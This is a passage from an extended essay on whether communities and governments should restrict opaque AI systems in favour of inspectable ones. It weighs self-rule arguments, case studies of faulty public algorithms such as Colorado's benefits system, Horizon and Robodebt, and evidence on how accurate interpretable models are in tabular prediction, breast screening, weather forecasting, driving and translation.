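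These decisions by the Amish show that a community can limit a technology selectively and revise the limits as it learns more. But the Amish care mainly about how a tool affects their life together, rather than whether they can understand it. A district that allows an offline computer accepts a processor that no member could explain, yet it forbids a telephone in the kitchen however well people understand it. The Amish example therefore supports a community's right to decide about its tools much better than it supports a restriction on opaque ones.

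Education Week reported in September 2026 (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*) that the two largest school districts in the United States had announced limits on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Both districts had earlier blocked ChatGPT, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York City in January 2023, though New York City reversed its block that May. Under a ban on generative AI, students can still use a calculator or a spreadsheet, or write a program. In practice, such a ban roughly follows the boundary between opaque and inspectable systems, because today's generative systems are large neural networks, but it would not cover an opaque network that only graded tests.

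The self-rule argument supports such limits, though the districts may have had different reasons for them. A pupil who never learns to write an essay without a chatbot cannot later choose to do without one. But the argument also supports lifting the limits once pupils have learned to write.

### Whether a majority may bind those who want the tool

The farmers' assembly might vote to go back to the rota over the objection of one farmer who wants to use the network for her own fields. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society may use force against a member only to prevent harm to others. If her use of the network harms nobody else, Mill's principle gives the majority no right to forbid it, however much they value understanding their tools.

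The majority can reply that allowing a tool also restricts people's choices. Once most farmers have switched to the network, the mechanics who serviced the old gates will find other work, and a farmer who preferred the rota will have to switch too. When everybody draws on one canal, someone has to give up their preference, and a vote is a reasonable way to decide who. This reply is strong for tools that run something shared, such as a canal, a court or a benefits office, but weak for a chatbot someone uses at home, because her neighbours can usually carry on without one.

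A community could instead tell its dissenters that they are free to leave. The philosopher Chandran Kukathas treats this freedom as the main protection members need against a group's authority. The Amish protect it better than most communities, since they baptise people only when they are old enough to choose, usually in their late teens or early twenties. People who grow up Amish and decline baptism can leave without formal punishment, but those who leave after baptism may be shunned, meaning that members, including relatives, limit their dealings with them.

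The philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that a right to leave is of little use to people who lack the education, money or confidence to exercise it, as women in traditional groups often do. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Children who leave school at 14 will find it harder to leave the community as adults. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting in part, thought the court should have considered what the children wanted.

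A congregation can therefore tell adult members who object to a restriction that they are free to leave. That is a fairly good answer for them, though a much worse one for their children. It is almost no answer from a national government, because few people can emigrate to avoid a ban. A legislature that wants to ban private use needs to show that the use harms others. It has much more freedom to choose which systems its own agencies run, and voters can reverse that choice.

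### Relying on experts and relying on suppliers

Most citizens can't read source code, and no one could read all the code they depend on. According to Eurozine, the Firefox browser has about ten million lines and Facebook more than sixty million. If the farmers replaced their network with a readable program, nearly all of them would still have to trust a programmer, so it's fair to ask what they would gain.

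Weizenbaum knew that programmers could have too much power. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a chapter of the 1976 book, he calls the programmer a creator of universes "for which he alone is the lawgiver". The book also describes computer centres that keep a programmer on because only he understands his programs, as a bank might keep an employee because only he knows the combination to the safe. A valley that depended on one such programmer would be no freer than a valley that depended on one supplier.

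The farmers benefit from being able to replace the expert. With a readable program and the right to change it, they can ask a second programmer to check the first one's work, hire someone from the next valley, or send one of their children to learn the trade. They do not all have to understand the program, much as jurors do not have to be doctors to compare the testimony of two medical witnesses.

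But the right to change the program matters as much as being able to read it. If a company kept the code secret or forbade anyone else to modify it, the farmers would depend on the company just as before. If the company instead gave them the network's weights and training data, they could run the network on their own computers and pay a rival to retrain it. The company cannot read the network either, so its power over the farmers comes from the data, the equipment and the contract. The argument about suppliers' power therefore mainly supports ownership and competition.

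Inspectability still helps with repair. A programmer who corrects one line of a well-organised program can usually say which farms the change affects. A rival who retrains the network might get water to the dry field but could not tell the farmers what else had changed. This matters most when a mistake would do serious harm and be hard to notice.

Replacing the experts may not change who benefits. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* quotes Weizenbaum's claim that computers had helped preserve American institutions that might otherwise have had to reform or collapse. If the valley's largest landowners controlled the assembly, a readable program could serve them as well as an opaque one. Smaller farmers could more easily prove that a readable program favoured the landowners, but they would still need the votes to change it.

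A community's power to refuse a tool depends more on having an alternative than on understanding how the tool works. The farmers could keep the network and run the canal by rota for one week every year. They would lose a little of the harvest, but they would know how to draw up a rota when the company next raised its fee.

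## Whether inspectable systems get inspected and corrected

A readable rota helps the farmers only if somebody notices when it is wrong and can get it changed. The arguments about reasons, safety and self-rule all assume that errors in readable rules usually get noticed and corrected. The record is mixed. Governments have kept hand-written programs running for years after insiders knew of serious errors, but people have also used the text of a formula to get it withdrawn or rewritten.

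### Rules that only insiders could read

In September 2004 Colorado began using a single program to decide who received food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. State programmers translated the law into tables of rules, and a contractor built the software that applied them. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law imposed. Another cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. The program made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, and the state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent a year later.

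The state's programmers could read all of these rules, but the people subject to them could not, because the state never published the code. The program also kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Citron describes a woman who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. If the program classifies her as not homeless, she can't find out whether a caseworker entered something wrongly or a programmer misread the law. Publishing the code would have been of limited help because deciphering it would be slow and expensive, according to a systems analyst Citron spoke to.

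A newspaper reported the cancer rule in May 2005, but the state did not correct it until March 2007. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right answers, and officials issued 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the program's faults. Caseworkers had to approve each decision, which should have been a safeguard, but Citron cites research showing that people tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a malfunction. She thinks the errors came to light only because there were so many, and that unlawful rules in a less disastrous program might have stayed in place.

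Colorado still uses the system. Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) puts the cost of the current contractor at $30 million to $50 million a year. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), a caseworker could have to go through 80 screens for a single moderately complex application. The state can in principle hire another programmer to read and replace the code, as the farmers could, but a program of this size is very hard to replace in practice.

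Insiders kept quiet for much longer about Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office from 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran most branches as independent businesses, had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. When bugs made money appear to be missing, the Post Office demanded it from them and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions. The Independent reports that wrongful convictions continued until 2015 and that about 10,000 people could claim compensation by July 2025, when the public inquiry published the first volume of its report.

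Fujitsu's engineers could read Horizon's code and kept a log of known errors. Wyn Williams, chairman of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, is satisfied in its *Introduction* that a number of employees at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that a later version also showed illusory gains and losses. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as RTÉ quotes from the same volume. Defendants had neither the code nor the log, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise.

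The sub-postmasters got that evidence by suing as a group. Once their experts had the error log, the two sides could argue about individual bugs, and in December 2019 a judge found that many had affected branch accounts. Being able to examine bugs individually is a real advantage of ordinary code, but the ruling came twenty years after the launch. Establishing who knew what has taken even longer. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) reports 226 days of hearings and 298 witnesses.

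In both cases, the people with a reason to look for errors could not see the rules, which were available only to people with little reason to publicise what they found. A restriction on neural networks would not have applied to either system.

### A rule that an inspector read and passed

Robodebt is a harder case for supporters of the boundary, because its central rule was short and an independent official examined it. Australia bases benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often had only an annual figure. The program averaged that figure over the year, or over the period the employer had given, unless the person could prove her actual earnings.

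Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then stops work to study. From January to June she claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. (The real rates were more complicated.) She correctly reports no income and receives 13 full payments, so she owes nothing. But the program averages her yearly income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit by half of A$900, to A$50. It therefore calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 and adds a 10 percent penalty, for a total of A$6,435.

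Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full-time for half a year and then claimed a student benefit. When she took the government to court, officials recalculated her debt of A$2,754 and got A$1.48, according to The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019). Her irregular income was typical. An analysis of government data in The Conversation found that only about 5 percent of people with earnings while on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income throughout the year.

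The robo-debt system was in use from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* reports that the department began 10,000 to 20,000 cases a week after automation. ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* describes class-action evidence that the unlawful debts totalled at least A$1.76 billion across about 433,000 people.

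Officials understood the rule before it came into force. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme describes the sequence in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Late in 2014, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required using actual fortnightly income. The proposal sent to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

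In early 2017, after newspapers had reported many false debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. The Ombudsman examined the program's business rules and reported that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Ministers then cited the report whenever anyone questioned the scheme. The Ombudsman had seen the lawyers' warning, but senior officials claimed that the department had since changed the proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people.

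The arithmetic was clear, but the Ombudsman misjudged whether the rules complied with the law. To see that the arithmetic was unlawful, the Ombudsman needed either an honest account of the law or the determination to press the question without one.

Most people who received a debt notice were in a worse position, because the notice did not explain the calculation. Many of the department's own staff knew no more about it. One member of the compliance team told a union that the team never had a chance to examine the program before launch and could have pointed out many problems.

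Appeals did expose the error. Some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal held that an average could not prove what anyone had earned in a given fortnight, and they set the debts aside. The department obeyed each ruling for the claimant involved but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other claimants could not rely on them. When Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In Amato's case, the court finally declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

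The rule's simplicity helped once the question reached a court. The government's chief legal adviser could reject the method without a technical investigation, and the department could identify the debts based on it. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, including a further settlement that a court approved in June 2026, according to The New Daily (2026).

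### Formulas that outsiders challenged

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A formula in wide use from 2009 adjusted the estimate for age and sex, and multiplied it by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the United States, a patient could start accumulating time on the waiting list for a transplant when the estimate fell to 20. If the formula gave 18 before the multiplication, a white patient qualified, but a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex had an estimate of 20.9 and did not.

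Any doctor could read the race term in the kidney function formula, and laboratories often printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. Medical students and doctors campaigned against the term, some hospitals dropped it, and in 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a new formula without it. The national transplant network later told hospitals to recalculate Black patients' waiting times, and by early 2024 more than 14,000 of these patients had gained credit averaging about two years.

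The formula for estimating kidney function included a race term from 1999 until 2021, even though the formula was public. Its developers had included race because, in their data, Black participants had higher creatinine than white participants with the same kidney function. Removing the term made the estimates slightly too low on average for Black patients and slightly too high for others. People still had to decide whether to accept those errors in order to treat patients alike, but they could argue about an exact number. In an opaque model, changing the entry for race might have shown a different effect for each patient.

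English school-leavers got a much faster correction. In 2020, after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, the regulator Ofqual awarded A-level grades by formula. In most subjects at most schools, the share of students who would get a particular grade was

*C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*),

where *C* is the share of the school's recent students who got that grade. The formula then adjusted for the ability of this year's group: *q* is the share that national patterns predicted from these students' earlier exam results, *p* is the same prediction for the school's previous students, and *r* is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results were on record. Teachers ranked their students, and Ofqual handed out the grades in that order.

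Suppose nobody at a school had recently got the top grade in physics, and this year's students had earlier results much like their predecessors'. Then *C* is zero and *q* equals *p*, so the formula gives no student a top grade, however good their work was. For very small classes, Ofqual used the teachers' grades, which tended to be higher, and private schools had more of these classes.

Students received their results on 13 August, and nearly 40 percent of the grades were lower than their teachers had recommended. Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages the same day. Statisticians used the report to explain which students had lost out and why. Students protested, and on 17 August the government let them keep their teachers' grades where those were higher.

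The speed probably had more to do with the circumstances than with the formula. Hundreds of thousands of families got the results on the same morning, students could compare them with their teachers' expectations, and university places depended on the results. Students would have protested against an opaque model too. They had a better argument because they could use the published formula to prove that some students could not have earned the grade they wanted. The Royal Statistical Society and a committee of MPs had raised concerns before the results came out, but these had not prevented the formula's use.

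A published score can also have an effect that few readers notice. Since 2018 the United Kingdom has offered most livers from deceased donors to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. The score uses 28 facts about the patient and donor to predict how many of the next five years the patient would live with the transplant, then subtracts how many she would live without it. It is an interpretable learned model, with weights that developers fitted to past cases.

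In a hypothetical case, a 30-year-old would live for three of the next five years without a liver transplant, and a 60-year-old for one and a half. With a transplant, each would live for four and a half of those five years. The score counts only the time gained within five years, so the younger patient scores 1.5 and the older one 3, although the younger patient might gain several decades of life. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and other computer scientists traced much of the problem to the five-year limit.

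The five-year limit was never secret, but its consequence became clear only when doctors and researchers looked at which patients got livers and worked out why the young ones were waiting. Being able to read the scheme's rules helped them find the reason. It didn't lead to a quick correction, partly because the people who run the scheme could point to a fall in deaths on the waiting list as evidence that the scheme worked.

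### Amsterdam's attempt to build in inspection

Amsterdam tried to find such problems before it relied on a model. Its welfare office developed Smart Check to select applications to investigate for possible errors or fraud. The model was an explainable boosting machine, the type that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, with a graph for each of the 15 facts it used. These included the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, but not nationality, sex or age. The city hired outsiders to check the model for bias and consulted a council that represented welfare recipients.

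In tests on past cases, the first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, and the developers reweighted cases in the training data to correct this. In 2023 the city piloted the model on about 1,600 new applications to measure whether it would send fewer people to investigation and pick the right ones more often than caseworkers did, and whether its mistakes fell evenly on different groups.

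It failed on all three, and the city abandoned it that November. According to an investigation that Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published in 2025, the model flagged more people than the existing process but was no better at finding the right ones. It was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often.

No one could have read this bias directly from the graphs, because nationality and sex were not among the 15 facts. The team found it by recording each applicant's nationality and sex and counting the mistakes in each group, which would have worked equally well with a neural network. The city stopped the model quickly because officials had decided beforehand what to measure and were willing to act on the result. Some of the welfare recipients on the council also objected to the city treating applicants as suspects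 at all, and a successful pilot would not have resolved that objection.

### Whether people catch mistakes in a model they can see

People who use a model every day might catch its errors if they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. They published their plans in advance, so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

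Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up weighted facts, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The model used either two facts or eight. By design, all versions made the same predictions, so any difference in behavior had to come from what participants saw.

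Participants who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but they were no more likely to follow the model when doing so would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake, for example on an unusual apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom, they were worse at noticing and correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded them. A person checking the sum may not ask whether the model can sensibly be applied to such an apartment.

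Later research is consistent with this, though it mostly concerns explanations rather than transparent models. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that explaining an AI system's advice to people did not significantly change how well they performed together with the system.

These experiments are strong evidence against relying on front-line staff to catch errors just because the model is readable. Colorado's caseworkers were in much the same position as the participants, but they had less time and real claimants waiting. The experiments are weaker evidence about specialists who study a model before anyone uses it. The researchers in the pneumonia project had months, knew how hospitals treat asthmatics, and were looking for faults. A legislature that adopts the boundary should therefore pay for reviewers like these and should not count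 a caseworker's approval as a check.

### What readability adds to publication, audit and appeal

If Colorado had published its rules and kept proper records, lawyers for cancer patients could have compared the Medicaid limits with the statute in an afternoon, which they could not have done with a neural network's published weights. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government make the business rules and algorithms behind its automated decisions available for independent experts to examine. This recommendation achieves much less if the experts cannot understand what they are given.

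Audits of results depend less on being able to read how a system works. Amsterdam's method of counting wrongly flagged applicants would work on any kind of system, as would checking Robodebt's figures against a sample of payslips. The commission also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness and technical faults. Such a body could find that an opaque system was making too many mistakes, but it might struggle to identify which past decisions to reverse.

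A right of appeal helps the person who uses it, but Robodebt's tribunal rulings left the rule in place for everyone else. The commission recommended publishing first-level decisions that reach important conclusions of law. Such decisions help many more people when the system is a readable rule, because a finding that the rule is unlawful applies to everyone whose case depended on it. If a tribunal finds only that a neural network got one claimant's income wrong, other claimants still have to challenge their own results separately.

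Citron notes that when American courts decide how much procedure a claimant is owed, they weigh the cost against the benefit, usually as if the cost would recur in every case. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to examine a benefits program and finds an error that cost the claimant $1,000. If the same error cost 500 other people $1,000 each, the examination is worth $500,000 to them, and the corrected program costs almost nothing to apply to later claimants. Citron concludes that courts should count all of these people when deciding whether to pay for the expert.

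## What a restriction would cost

Experts can fix the errors they find in a readable program, but the program may still be less accurate than an opaque one. If opaque systems make fewer mistakes overall, a society that gives them up will have more missed cancers, bad loans and road injuries. The loss of accuracy is usually small where the data would fit in a spreadsheet and the outcome depends partly on luck, and large where the data are pictures, speech or text.

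### A short rule list against COMPAS

Rudin argued in 2019 that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate. Her claim concerns structured data, such as tables with clearly defined columns for age or number of past offences. On such data, she says, neural networks and other complex methods often do no better than logistic regression or a list of rules if analysts have prepared the data well.

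Her main example is the three-rule list from Florida. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares lists from the same algorithm with COMPAS on the records that ProPublica had collected. The researchers divided the records into ten parts and tested each list on the part they had left out when fitting it. On average, the lists correctly predicted whether a person would reoffend within two years 66.5 percent of the time, and COMPAS did so 66.0 percent of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. This is effectively a tie, because the results varied by nearly two percentage points from one part of the data to another.

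The result is good evidence that courts did not need COMPAS, but weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is a hand-designed score. The comparison is only between a short list and a long questionnaire. Other studies test Rudin's claim more directly. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid got about 67 percent accuracy from a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions. A more flexible method, which could combine seven facts in complicated ways, did no better. Much of what determines whether someone is arrested again is probably not in the records.

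Equal accuracy did not make the short lists fairer. Like COMPAS, they wrongly flagged Black people much more often than white people.

However, staff are less likely to make data-entry errors with short lists. COMPAS requires more than 130 facts about each defendant. If staff enter 1 percent of facts incorrectly, the chance that all 130 are right is 0.99^130, or 27 percent. For a list that uses three facts, the chance is 97 percent.

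Rudin also thinks that readability can improve accuracy. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some of them accounts of cables from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. But because the team could interpret the results, they found faults in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark that tests every method on the same fixed dataset cannot measure this gain.

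### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models fit most datasets about equally well. As *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) recounts, he named this the *Rashomon effect*, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Researchers now use the term *Rashomon set* for the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best model's.

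Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 borrowers, and the best possible model would be right about only 70 percent of them because repayment also depends on illness, job loss and luck. A model's score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so the bank cannot reliably tell a model that is right 70 percent of the time from one that is right 69 percent of the time. Among models this close in accuracy, one might rely on missed payments, another on savings, and a third on a complicated combination of forty facts.

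*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one, is likely to include a simple model. The argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, where distance is how much two models differ as functions. Suppose the Rashomon set has room for several balls of radius δ, each centered on a complex model, with the centers at least 2δ apart. Each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls. A larger set has room for more balls, so it is likely to contain more simple models.

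Noise in the data makes the set of about equally good models larger. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces this partly to how analysts work. A very flexible model tends to fit the noise and then fail on new cases. Analysts therefore switch to a simpler family of models, in which a larger share of the candidates are about equally good.

The argument fails when outcomes are nearly certain. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) cautions that problems with little noise may have fewer good models than noisy ones. Detecting a chair in a photograph is a problem with little noise, since there is a right answer and a good classifier finds it more than 99 percent of the time. The argument also fails when no simple model is nearly as accurate as the complex ones. A short list of rules about individual pixels cannot recognise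 a chair, because the chair might be anywhere in the picture and facing any way.

Rudin admits that finding a good simple model can be very hard even when one exists, and many organisations have no analysts who know how to do it.

### The newest comparisons on tables

The strongest interpretable method in most recent tests is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the type of model that Caruana's team used for pneumonia and Amsterdam used for welfare. The usual opaque alternatives are *boosted trees*, which add up hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. LightGBM and XGBoost are popular programs for building them.

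EBMs nearly match boosted trees. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 24 real and 16 artificial datasets, using AUC. For loan defaults, for example, AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random borrower who defaulted than to a random borrower who did not. Guessing gives 0.5. On the real datasets, the boosted-tree model LightGBM averaged 0.9094 and the EBM 0.9080, so LightGBM ranked about one more pair in 700 correctly. On the artificial datasets, the EBM was slightly ahead.

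Smaller studies also support Rudin. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) cites tests in which an EBM equalled or beat XGBoost at predicting income, heart disease and card fraud, though those figures come from the documentation of the software package that provides EBMs. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier study of 16 tasks in drug research, in which interpretable models were only somewhat less accurate.

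The largest comparison of interpretable and opaque methods is evidence against her view. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51, after rejecting duplicates, artificial data and tables that gave away the answer. It tested each method with up to 200 settings. The best version of the EBM came 22nd out of 44 entries. On average, the best method for each dataset had 14.4 percent less error than the EBM and 30.6 percent less than a linear model.

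The gap has since widened. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard for the same 51 datasets, by then with 99 entries. The best EBM entry had an average rank of 55. The best method on each dataset had 20.6 percent less error than the EBM and 33.8 percent less than the linear model. Cheng and colleagues developed one of the competing networks, but they rank it only 11th.

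The new leaders are neural networks that developers train in advance, mostly on large numbers of artificial tables. A bank gives such a network its past records and a new application, and the network produces a prediction without further training. Such a network is even harder to inspect than an ordinary one, because its prediction for one applicant may depend on every record the bank supplied as well as on the weights.

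These gaps are smaller than they sound. For yes-or-no questions, the benchmark defines error as 1 minus the AUC. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.90, its error is 0.10, and a method with 20.6 percent less error has an AUC of about 0.92. The 20.6 percent figure also compares the EBM with the best method on each dataset, which nobody can identify beforehand. By the same measure, LightGBM was 17.1 percent behind the best methods. The leaderboard's ratings imply that the top network would beat the EBM on about 98 percent of datasets, but often by a small margin.

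In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to the US Senate, Rudin said that "interpretable models are as accurate as black box models for tabular data". Her claim therefore holds up well against boosted trees, the standard opaque method for tables when she made it, but less well against the newest networks. It is no longer true in general. It may still be true for bail and parole, where outcomes are very noisy, but TabArena cannot settle this because its curators left out datasets that raised obvious ethical concerns.

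How much a restriction would worsen predictions also depends on how readable the model has to be. An EBM may have dozens of graphs, while Rudin's favourite models fit on an index card. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results for ordinary decision trees on seven datasets, using a score out of 100 that balances false alarms against missed cases. The trees scored 1.5 to 7 points below XGBoost on five datasets, and 10 and 19 points below it on the other two. Logistic regression did nearly as well as XGBoost on some of the datasets, but on one it scored 36 and XGBoost scored 97. Requiring models that fit on an index card everywhere would sometimes make predictions much worse.

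An agency limited to interpretable models could not tell in advance which would be most accurate, so it would have to try several. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) were best overall. For yes-or-no predictions, which include most decisions about people, the other methods had no stable ranking, and features of the data such as its size did not predict which would be best. Some methods are also slow to train. An algorithm that searches for the smallest accurate decision tree took about 100 times as long as the usual method, and its trees were smaller but no more accurate.

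### Breast screening

A mammogram is an X-ray image with millions of pixels, so the argument for simple models does not apply to it directly. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether a neural network could take over part of this work.

The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a network gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The network also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images, but radiologists decided whom to call back.

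Screening with AI found 338 cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, under double reading. False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. In results published in 2026, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These results established that AI screening was not appreciably worse, but the lower rate with AI could have been due to chance.

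If these rates held elsewhere, a programme screening a million women without the network would find about 1,400 fewer cancers in a round and need many more hours of radiologists' time. The trial did not measure deaths, so nobody can yet say how many would result from the missed cancers.

Inspectable software has not done as well. Earlier programs marked suspicious areas on mammograms largely by using features engineers had designed, such as a spot's brightness and shape. American clinics used them widely from the early 2000s. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared several hundred thousand mammograms read with and without these programs and found no improvement in accuracy.

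Rudin thinks researchers can build networks whose reasoning people can follow. Her group's *prototype networks* compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, for example, such a network scores how closely the bird's head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, then adds up the scores. She says these networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. Her group also helped develop AsymMirai, which predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer from differences between her breasts. In tests on about 82,000 patients, it had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within a year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, the opaque network it simplifies.

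These designs are useful but only partly inspectable, so a strict boundary would exclude them. A doctor can see which two patches of tissue the system compared, but she cannot follow the neural network's calculation of how similar they are.

### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have an excellent alternative to neural networks. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates what happens in each one over the next few minutes, using equations for the movement of air, heat and water. It repeats this until it reaches the day of the forecast. A learned model such as GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, doesn't use these equations. GraphCast predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago, then feeds its predictions back in to forecast further ahead.

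Rémi Lam and colleagues at DeepMind compared GraphCast, their learned weather model, with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 1,380 combinations of quantity, altitude and time ahead. GraphCast was more accurate on 90 percent of them. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine, while the physics-based model needed a supercomputer for about an hour. ECMWF has run its own learned model alongside the physics-based one since February 2025.

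The learned models are worse in some important situations. In 2025 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of them on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's physics-based model was consistently more accurate, and the learned models tended to underestimate the records. This fits the safety argument, because a record is by definition outside the range of past data. The learned models also depend on the physics-based ones, because developers train them on a history of the atmosphere that ECMWF reconstructed by combining observations with a physics-based model.

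A ban would therefore make everyday forecasts somewhat less accurate and considerably more expensive. Forecasters could manage without learned models, though they could not easily manage without physics-based ones.

A physics-based model does not fully meet the definition of an inspectable system either. Its code contains the rules, but nobody could work through a forecast by hand. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) cite the philosopher Eric Winsberg's view that climate models are partly opaque even to their builders, who don't always know why a model succeeds or fails. Doboszewski and Elder would allow opaque learned methods in astronomy only where other methods provide independent checks. Weather centres meet that condition as long as they keep running both physics-based and learned models. This is a reason to protect the physics-based models rather than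 forbid the learned ones.

Doboszewski and Elder also describe a loss of speed, which accuracy scores don't measure. Astronomers are interested in learned methods mainly because telescopes produce data faster than people can analyse it. A black hole image published in 2025 used observations from 2021.

### Driving and language

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million miles driven by its cars without a human driver and found that they had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company's figures apply to the places where it operates. The same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, the kind of unusual situation that testing tends to miss.

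The comparison is with human drivers, so it does not show that an opaque system drives better than an inspectable one would. Nobody has an inspectable system that can drive in city traffic without supervision. In 2007, six cars running largely hand-written software finished a race through the streets of a closed air base in California, but the course had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic. Human drivers are still the right comparison for estimating the effects of a ban, because people would drive themselves or take a taxi.

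Parts of a driving system could be readable even if the whole is not. Engineers can write rules by hand for the maximum speed or the minimum distance from a pedestrian, and apply them to a neural network's output. But the car first has to recognise the pedestrian, and engineers depend on neural networks for that.

Inspectable programs lag furthest behind opaque systems in language. Rudin told the Senate that language generation, like speech recognition and computer vision, benefits from extremely complex models. Programmers spent decades trying to translate with handwritten grammar rules and dictionaries. Later systems used huge learned tables of matching phrases, whose entries a person could at least look up. When Google replaced its phrase tables with a neural network in 2016, its researchers reported about 60 percent fewer translation errors on several major language pairs. No readable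 program today comes close to a large language model at translating a letter, summarising a report or answering an unexpected question.

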